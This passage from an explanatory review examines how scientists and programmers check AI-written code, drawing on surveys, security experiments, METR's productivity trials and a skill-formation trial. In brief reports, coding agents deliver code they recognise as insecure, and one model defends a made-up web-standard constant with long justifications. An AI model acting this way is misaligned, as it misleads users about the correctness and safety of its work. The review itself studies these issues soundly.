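| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with an earlier or known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
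| Used unit tests or another test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many accounts mention several checks. Running the code reveals little about silent errors, but some people who wrote only that they ran it may also have looked at the results. The counts may therefore understate how much people checked, although some people may have overstated their checks to appear careful.

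When asked about their programming in general, 28.7% of the same 506 people said they used unit tests at least about half the time, roughly ten times the share who mentioned a test suite for the task they described. Some may have run tests without mentioning them. Others may test only larger programs, although a short script can produce the main result of a paper.

How people checked depended on the task. Of the 100 accounts about making plots, 56 mentioned looking at the plot. This is a reasonable way to check that the bars have the right colours, but a plot can look fine after the code has dropped some of the data. People most often mentioned running the code and nothing else when they were fixing an error message, in 31 of 88 accounts. If the message disappears, the code may be right, or the assistant may have removed the step that caused the error, and the accounts don't show which happened.

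Scientists were more thorough with mathematical and scientific computing. Only 7 of those 59 accounts mentioned just running the code, and 34 described more than one check. One person compared the program's output with a few electrical current balances worked out by hand. Some respondents doing other kinds of work also checked carefully. One made two small data files with easily determined answers and ran the code on them. Another, fitting a statistical model, used a smaller dataset with a known regression result. These people had found ways around the lack of a known right answer, though they may not have thought of them as software tests.

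Time pressure discouraged such care. One respondent said that as the work became longer and more complicated, they read less of the code and relied more on running it, even though long, complicated programs have more places where an error can go unnoticed.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty argue that whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the scientist and the AI matters more than whether it is formal. A known result, a hand calculation or a colleague's opinion comes at least partly from outside, while running the code, looking at its output and asking the AI for an explanation stay within the exchange. Four of the checks in the table clearly bring in outside evidence: consulting a reference, comparing with a known result, asking a colleague and checking the mathematics by hand. Together they come up 99 times, so at most a fifth of the accounts mention any of them.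 A few more may belong in this group, since a test suite can also contain answers that the scientist worked out independently.

### Confidence and checking

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could evaluate the tool's output. Their confidence was almost unrelated to the number of checks they described (a correlation of 0.05). Adding the five most common checks to a statistical model that already included programming experience did not significantly improve its predictions of confidence either.

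Two other ratings better predicted respondents' confidence in evaluating the output: their confidence that the AI could do the task (a correlation of 0.33) and their confidence that they could do it alone (0.30). The correlation with confidence in the AI fits the idea that trust in the tool partly replaces checking, but it doesn't prove it. The written accounts were short and left things out, which would make any real link between checks and confidence look weaker. Most people also mentioned only one or two checks, so there was little variation to compare. Only 14 people mentioned a test suite, too few for O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty to analyse whether those people were more confident than the rest.

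Experienced programmers were more confident than beginners that they could do the task alone and could evaluate the result, but they mentioned about as many checks. People with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves on the task they described, while people with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Beginners may have been using AI for work they couldn't do alone, in which case they had less knowledge to check it with.

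None of this shows whether the confidence was justified, because nobody examined the code. O'Brien's interviewees were also confident, and three of them had missed errors, but the study covered only 14 people at one university. O'Brien also cites an experiment in which programmers overlooked wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, though that result may not carry over to scientists.

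The sample also limits the conclusions. About 98% of the 506 respondents worked in the United States, most of them at universities, and many received the survey through a University of Michigan mailing list. Habits may differ in countries where laboratories employ more software engineers or where science degrees teach students to test code. Each respondent also described a single episode of their own choosing, which may have been unusually memorable or successful.

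### From chats to agents

Chat logs record what people type into an assistant, so they don't depend on memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up after about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

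Scientists may have checked some of the other two-thirds. A scientist who copies code out of the chat, runs it and finds it correct may have nothing more to ask, so the log doesn't show the check. But a request for revision may be about wording rather than correctness. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, so the one-third figure is also weak evidence about code in particular.

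Scientists seem to want more help with checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. They reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week, but also a substantial demand for ways to verify what the AI produced.

All the detailed accounts of how scientists check AI-written code come from a time when most scientists used chat assistants. Only 7 of the 506 researchers named Claude Code as their main tool, and 8 named Cursor. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty say their data, collected in the summer of 2025, reflect a period that has already passed. They expect scientists who use agents to spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks were suitable.

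The most common check in these accounts, running the program and looking for error messages, is also less useful with agents, because an agent has usually run the program already. Scientists can still learn more by looking closely at the output or comparing it with a case whose answer they know. No survey has yet measured how often scientists who use agents do either. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty think that finding out will probably require watching scientists at work, because their checks may leave no trace in the code or the chat log.

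## Experiments on code security and misplaced confidence

Unlike the surveys of scientists, experiments by security researchers measure both how secure people's code is and how secure they believe it is. The participants were programmers rather than scientists, and the best-known experiment used an AI model that is now several generations old. Still, these studies show in detail how someone can run and test a program and miss what is wrong with it.

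### An experiment with an early model

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, analysed the work of 47 people who spent up to two hours on short programming tasks. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professionals. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without an AI assistant, with odds of about two to one in favour of having it because they wanted plenty of data on how people used it. The assistant group had 33 people and the other group had 14. Everyone could search the web.

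The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for completing code that came out before ChatGPT. Participants typed requests into a separate panel and copied whatever they wanted into their programs. Two of the researchers read every solution and graded its correctness and its security separately, so an answer could be correct and insecure. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. For the other five, these are the shares of people whose answers had no security mistakes:

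| Task | With AI | Without AI | A typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | No protection against tampering |
| Sign a message with a secret key | 3% | 21% | Poor source of random numbers |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | Shortcuts that lead out of the folder |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% | A typed name can act as a command |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% | Numbers too large for the memory set aside |

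People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, and the C task gave mixed results. But the control group had only 14 people, so each person shifts its percentages by seven points. The clearest difference was in encryption, where 17 of the 33 AI users wrote code that the graders called insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 others. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 1.7% of the time.

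The database result is uncertain because Perry and colleagues report two different figures for the control group. They write that 36% of AI users and 7% of the control group left the database open to attack, a statistically significant difference. Their table of results puts the control group's figure at 21%, and with that figure the difference is not significant under the same kind of test.

In a combined analysis of all five tasks, adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant (odds ratio 0.53). The 95% confidence interval, 0.28 to 1.02, just includes no effect. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that this early model made people's code less secure, and weaker evidence about by how much.

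### Encryption that works and isn't safe

One AI user had been programming for 48 years and had taken a security class. When asked for encryption code, the assistant wrote a program using a respectable modern method. The program turned a message into unreadable ciphertext and, with the key, back into the original, so it would have passed a test that encrypted and then decrypted a text.

The method combines each byte *m* of the message with a byte *k* that only someone with the key can calculate. The ciphertext is *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means flipping the bits of *m* wherever *k* has a 1. Doing this a second time restores *m*. Now suppose an attacker who doesn't have the key flips some bits *d* of the ciphertext on its way to the receiver. Decryption then gives

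(*c* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k* = *m* ⊕ *d*,

which is the original message with the same bits flipped. Computers usually store the character "1" as 00110001 and "9" as 00111001, which differ in a single bit. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in "Pay $100" can turn it into "Pay $900" without ever reading the message.

The standard defence is an authentication tag, a short code calculated from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two don't match. The assistant's code didn't return the tag, so the participant assumed it wasn't needed and submitted the program.

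Testing didn't help a participant with 44 years of experience either. The assistant's code for signing messages lacked a line that loads a library. The participant worked this out from the error messages, added the line, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The tests checked that the program could sign messages, but not whether the signatures were secure.

### Who felt confident, and who wrote safer code

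After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The average rating was higher among AI users than in the control group on every task, including the four on which AI users did worse. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the 2.0 is unreliable because it comes from only two people.

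AI users who trusted the assistant less tended to write safer code. On the folder task, those with secure answers rated their trust in its security at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. On the message-signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53, but only one AI user solved that task securely, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

People who reworked their requests also did better. Some changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

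These are correlations, because participants chose how much to trust the assistant and how hard to work on their requests. Greater knowledge of security may have led some participants to distrust the assistant, edit its code and write safer programs. On most tasks, those with security experience copied its output less often. Participants also rated their trust after the work, so someone who had just caught the assistant in a mistake would naturally report less trust.

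Later studies suggest that distrust alone does little to stop people from submitting insecure code. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rigged an AI assistant to suggest insecure code to 61 students. Of the 31 who said they distrusted the security of AI code, 28 submitted the insecure code. The three students who avoided it on the first task were all in this group, but that would happen by chance about one time in eight if distrust made no difference.

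Warnings don't reliably work either. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers Security Behavior*, freelance developers had to store passwords, and most worked with an assistant that recommended an outdated method. Of those who were warned about insecure recommendations, 32% still accepted weak suggestions, believing they were secure.

Giving people a specific goal seems to help more. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 freelance developers to be told to store passwords securely, to use AI, to do both, or neither. The security instruction significantly improved the code, and adding the instruction to use AI didn't weaken this effect. The random assignment supports a causal conclusion, but only about one familiar problem with well-known solutions that a developer can ask for by name.

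### Why another early study found little added risk

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) described a similar experiment from about the same time and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 58 students two weeks to write up to 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and often make dangerous mistakes. Half had an autocomplete assistant running on code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI model.

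Three of the researchers counted the flaws in the code together, without knowing which group had written it. They tested whether the AI group's rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the control group's, a margin they borrowed from medical trials. The data supported this for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program (*p* = 0.04). For functions that also passed their tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), even though the AI group's average rate was 22% lower than the control group's.

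The comparison also depends on how one counts flaws. The AI group had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. Both groups therefore wrote code with many security flaws, and Sandoval (2026) warns in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that "no worse than control" does not mean safe.

Both experiments relied mostly on students, so the different results more likely come from the tasks than from the participants. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, security often depended on one choice, such as which library or encryption method to use, and the assistant could make that choice for the user in a single answer. In *Lost at C*, most flaws came from careless memory handling, a mistake people also make without an assistant. Students who had the AI wrote 60% of their code themselves, and that portion contained 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's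 suggestions were about as faulty as the students' own code.

The one C task that Perry and colleagues set also showed no clear harm from AI. Sandoval suggests that everyone makes so many mistakes in C that they could hide a difference between groups, and that an experiment with web applications might have the opposite result. The students in *Lost at C* also received short suggestions as they typed and had far more time, which may have led them to think more about each line. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

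### Newer assistants

Experiments published in 2026 did not replicate the finding that AI makes people's code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built the login page and other parts of a small web application. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Among working programs, the average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences favoured AI but were not statistically significant.

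The benefit varied by type of flaw. Unsafe password storage appeared in 40% of programs written without AI and about 19% of those written with it. Another flaw, which lets a malicious website send requests in a logged-in user's name, appeared in about 95% of programs with or without AI. All three groups were fairly confident, rating the security of their work between 5.2 and 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale.

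Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers who each completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. On the harder task, which involved getting permission to read a user's Gmail account, Copilot raised the share of working programs from 45% to 91%. No program was fully secure on either task, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew the researchers would grade security. Only eight of the 44 recognized that the code they wrote without Copilot was insecure, and three recognized this about the code they wrote with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

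Misplaced confidence has therefore outlasted the early models, but it was there without AI too. The newer experiments give little support to the idea that assistants cause it. (Developers can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them, which is a separate mistake.)

Better models probably explain part of the change. The early assistant often built database commands by pasting in whatever the user had typed, so a user could delete a table by typing a command in place of a name. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) reports that newer assistants generally avoid this by keeping the typed text separate from the command. They still produced code with weaknesses that depend on how the parts of an application work together.

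Coding agents still often produce unsafe code. According to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly contained flaws an attacker could exploit. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly available applications that people had built mostly by prompting an AI, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. Agents often recognized a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. But these figures don't show whether people working without AI would have done better, and neither of the 2026 experiments that included a no-AI group tested the coding agents of late 2026.

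### How security flaws resemble scientific errors

A security flaw is like a silent error in an analysis script because ordinary use reveals neither. The encryption program returns the right message until someone tampers with one, and the smoothing script with the wrong window produces believable firing rates. Both programs do roughly what the user asked for, so the user has to know what else to check.

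Security experts can look for the flaws listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of numbered types, and programs called scanners search code for many of them. A scanner can flag a database command that includes typed text, whatever the database contains. But if a scientist wanted a window of 5 milliseconds and the code uses 5 measurements, a scanner can't detect the mistake without the recording speed and the intended unit. Some scientific mistakes follow general patterns, such as testing a predictive model on the data used to fit it, but many are mistakes only for a particular dataset or question.

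Even in security, the scanners often weren't good enough for these experiments. Sandoval and colleagues found that automatic tools raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws, so they spent 66 person-hours reading the code of 58 students and a few AI-written programs. Mousavi and colleagues tried a tool known for its precision on one of their tasks, but it missed the relevant mistakes. They found no tool for the other task. Researchers who want to count errors in analysis code can expect to do at least as much reading, and they have no catalogue of errors to guide them.

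In another respect, scientific errors are easier to catch than security flaws. The flawed smoothing script gives wrong numbers on ordinary data, so a test on an artificial recording with realistic noise can expose it even if nobody knows which line is at fault. Checking ordinary messages won't expose the flawed encryption program, because its output is correct until an attacker interferes.

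## The 2025 trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

Many programmers in the security experiments were wrong about how safe their code was. In a trial run by the nonprofit METR in early 2025, experienced developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time, which seems easier to judge than security.

### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

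Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and tried to keep each job under two hours. They then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, but both can rise without more work getting done, because an assistant may write longer code for the same job. Setting the list of jobs in advance largely avoids this problem.

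The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly chose the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave them a short training session. It paid them $150 an hour. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and the measured time included any changes the reviewer asked for.

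### Slower, though it felt faster

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Negative numbers in this table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' average prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' average prediction | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% |
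| Measured change | +19% |

The developers therefore expected a job that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119. Afterwards, they believed that such a job had taken about 80 minutes.

The measured change comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task. If *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *A* is 1 when AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, then

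log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + error,

and the percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1. The adjustment matters because, by chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Comparing the raw averages would have given a slowdown of 34%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. The interval doesn't account for how the result might differ with other developers and other projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that the effect varies between repeated trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, 95% of repeated trials would give results between 55% less time and 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The evidence that these developers misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed developers in general.

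The developers reported the measured times themselves, but screen recordings gave a similar result. For tasks with recordings, the length of the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the developers' own figures. The developers knew fairly well how long a job had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which they had no way to observe.

The developers had some sense of which tasks suited AI, but they overestimated how much it helped overall. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, of a third or more.

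### Where the time went

METR staff watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing, in steps of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, they had 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it (about 4% of the time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

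Those shares would come to roughly 15 minutes of a 119-minute job. That time can't be taken as the cause of the slowdown, because the AI also did some work the developer would otherwise have done. In about a sixth of the recordings with AI allowed, the developer never prompted a model.

One participant was the only active maintainer of a program that imitates much of a web browser. The coin flips allowed AI on 9 of this developer's 19 tasks. The developer expected one of the nine, writing a large number of tests, to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The agent didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring files, and it made up new things to test instead of reproducing the bugs that users had reported. After the developer had reworded the request many times, it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again. On another task, a model kept adding a constant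 that doesn't exist in the official web standard, and it generated long justifications for the constant when the developer objected, which someone who didn't know the standard might have accepted.

This developer found some of the repetitive work more fun with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. After looking back at the notes from each task, the developer didn't think using AI had been faster.

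### The explanations METR tested

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and unclear evidence on the other nine. They call this analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many small groups.

Four of the five likely explanations for the slowdown concern how well the tools suited the work. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. Much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. The AI was also unreliable. Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and often tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer lost at least an hour this way before undoing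 everything and writing the code by hand.

The remaining likely explanation for the slowdown is that developers misjudged their own speed. Nobody had to use AI, but developers who believed it was helping had no reason to stop when it was wasting their time.

METR found it unlikely that the slowdown occurred because developers had used outdated models, broken the rules or dropped hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. It is less clear whether inexperience with the tools contributed. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the trial mainly showed how long it takes to learn to work with AI, and pointed out that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with it. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial report, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than those in the trial. METR also saw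 no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use, though one developer is too few to show whether improvement comes later.

### Why the second trial gave no reliable answer

In August 2025 METR began a similar trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The estimated change in time was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

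METR doesn't trust either number, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Assigning tasks by coin flip makes the two groups comparable, but the comparison covers only the tasks that developers submit. For example, a developer might have ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI, and AI might save 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. With AI, all ten would take 7 × 1.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 14.4 hours instead of 20, a saving of 28%. If the developer holds back the three jobs on which AI saves the most time, even a perfectly run trial of the other seven will find a saving of only 10%.

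This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from who or what enters a study. The first trial had a smaller one, because at least one developer held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour after the first trial, which probably made it harder to attract people who preferred working with AI.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

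METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in early 2025. It calls its data very weak evidence about the size of that increase. Part of the argument relies on developers' expectations of AI, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. But that trial also showed that developers could tell roughly which tasks suited AI, which is all the argument for a bias requires. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* filled in the missing tasks and developers with values deliberately chosen to favour AI and estimated a speed-up of 20%.

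### Self-reported gains in 2026

With trials harder to run, METR turned to a survey. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, published in May 2026, reports responses from 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

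A gain in speed can differ from a gain in value because people take on different work once it takes less time. METR develops this point in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not have been worth building.

METR doubts that even the gains in value were as large as people said. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and was confident that the two whose work it could see publicly were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR still considers average gains of the reported size plausible.

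Respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work in March 2025 by a factor of about 1.3. The developers in the first trial, who worked in roughly the same months, were slower with AI but thought it had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast.

Other estimates from 2026 suggest large gains but depend on strong assumptions. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven METR employees and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the analysis treats as a rough upper limit. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to conclude that coding agents had more than doubled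 the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code was still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code with AI on tasks forecast to take the same time, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

METR's latest experiment avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same job and some form of AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those who were assigned Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with its older Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The better model made a large difference on this task, but the experiment can't show how much time either model saved because nobody worked without AI.

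### Judging speed and judging checks

The slowdown in the first trial is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. It may not have applied to many scientists even in 2025. Becker and colleagues thought that AI could well speed up people who were starting small projects or working with unfamiliar code, and scientists write a lot of analysis scripts under those conditions.

The gap between felt and measured speed is more relevant to checking code, though developers sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance developers did a short, self-contained task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated the gain at about 35%. Across the wider literature, Wittig (2026) found in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* that studies of people's perceptions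 reported positive effects on productivity more often than objective measurements did.

It is still unclear why the developers in METR's trial misjudged their speed. Rush told IBM Think, for *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the trial doesn't fully answer this. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. Others noticed no difference in effort.

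METR's developers could see how long a job took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. A scientist who decides that a script has been checked enough has a similar problem, because the scientist sees only the errors that the checks caught. Among the 506 researchers who described how they checked AI-written code, confidence was almost unrelated to the number of checks. Researchers in a randomized trial of error-finding also felt that AI sped up their checking. The comparison with the developers is only an analogy, because misjudging time doesn't prove that someone misjudges errors.

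More recent data suggest that checking has become a larger part of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but colleagues then took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent a larger share of it back for changes. A programmer could easily notice the gain in productivity and overlook the extra reviewing, because colleagues do it.

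METR's trial did not measure whether developers missed errors. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and the finished work looked about as good with AI as without it. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes fixing code from tasks done with AI and 9 minutes fixing code from tasks done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a mistake that both the developer and the reviewer overlooked would not have added to the measured time.

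## Trials of learning to code with AI help

The developers in METR's trial already knew their projects well. But scientists often ask an assistant for a kind of code they have never written, and may hope to learn enough to check the next piece themselves. Several randomized trials have tested how much people learn when they program with AI help.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

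For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program switches to another task while it waits for something, such as a download.

The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One had to print a timer every second while other functions ran, and the other had to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone received an introduction to the relevant ideas and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

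Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Conceptual questions covered the ideas behind Trio, such as what happens to a program when a task it started fails. In code-reading questions, participants had to work out what a piece of code would do, and in debugging questions, what was wrong with faulty code. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a web search or by asking an AI.

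The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65% (*p* = 0.01). The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.738 standard deviations of individual scores (Cohen's *d*). If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random person who worked without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.2 to 1.3.

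Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, writes that AI users scored "17% lower". This is a difference in percentage points, since Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%, which would make the relative difference about 25%. Even 17 percentage points looks slightly too high, because 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. The smaller gap fits a chart in Anthropic's summary, where the group without AI averages about 65%. With these figures, AI users scored about 24% lower in relative terms.

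Participants with AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). Four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished, so the difference might have been larger without the time limit.

### Why the debugging scores matter most

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suggest that people learned to debug by encountering errors. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

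Some of these errors were typing mistakes, but programmers learned something about Trio from others. For example, `await trio.sleep(1)` makes a program pause for a second. Without `await`, Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, and prints a warning. By working out why the program didn't pause, the programmer learns how Trio schedules its tasks. People who received working code from the assistant ran into fewer of these problems.

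A scientist can ask an assistant to write code and even explain it, but must be able to recognize a fault to check the result independently. Weak debugging skills are therefore a bigger problem than forgetting a command's syntax. The quiz was easier than checking a real analysis script in one respect, because anyone answering a debugging question already knows that something is wrong. Someone with a finished script must first suspect a fault, and a silent error produces no warning like the one about `await`.

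### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
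| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin say that the higher-scoring 12 stayed mentally engaged with the task. If so, using AI did no harm to people who kept trying to understand the code.

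But only access to the assistant was randomized, and participants chose how to use it. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask a precise question about Trio and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost might keep asking the assistant to fix things, and their confusion would then explain both the requests and the low score. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect.

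Trials that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI tool can test the idea better. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such trials, which used methods such as a tutor that withholds answers or a requirement to take notes. In four, steering people towards active learning raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the other two was a programming trial, so it is less clear that the benefit extends to code.

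### Objections and replies

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that many participants retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. Goedecke calculates that the remaining AI users were 25% faster. This is a reasonable objection to using the trial as evidence that AI saves no time, although removing slow people from only one group undoes the benefit of random assignment. The objection doesn't affect the finding about learning, because those who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

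Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. In the trial, AI users could have done only about 9% more tasks in the same time. The argument is stronger when AI saves more time, but delegating ten similar analyses may teach little more than delegating one.

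GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, but it could solve both tasks. A better model would therefore not have been much more useful to someone who only wanted the code, though it might have given better explanations to those who asked for them.

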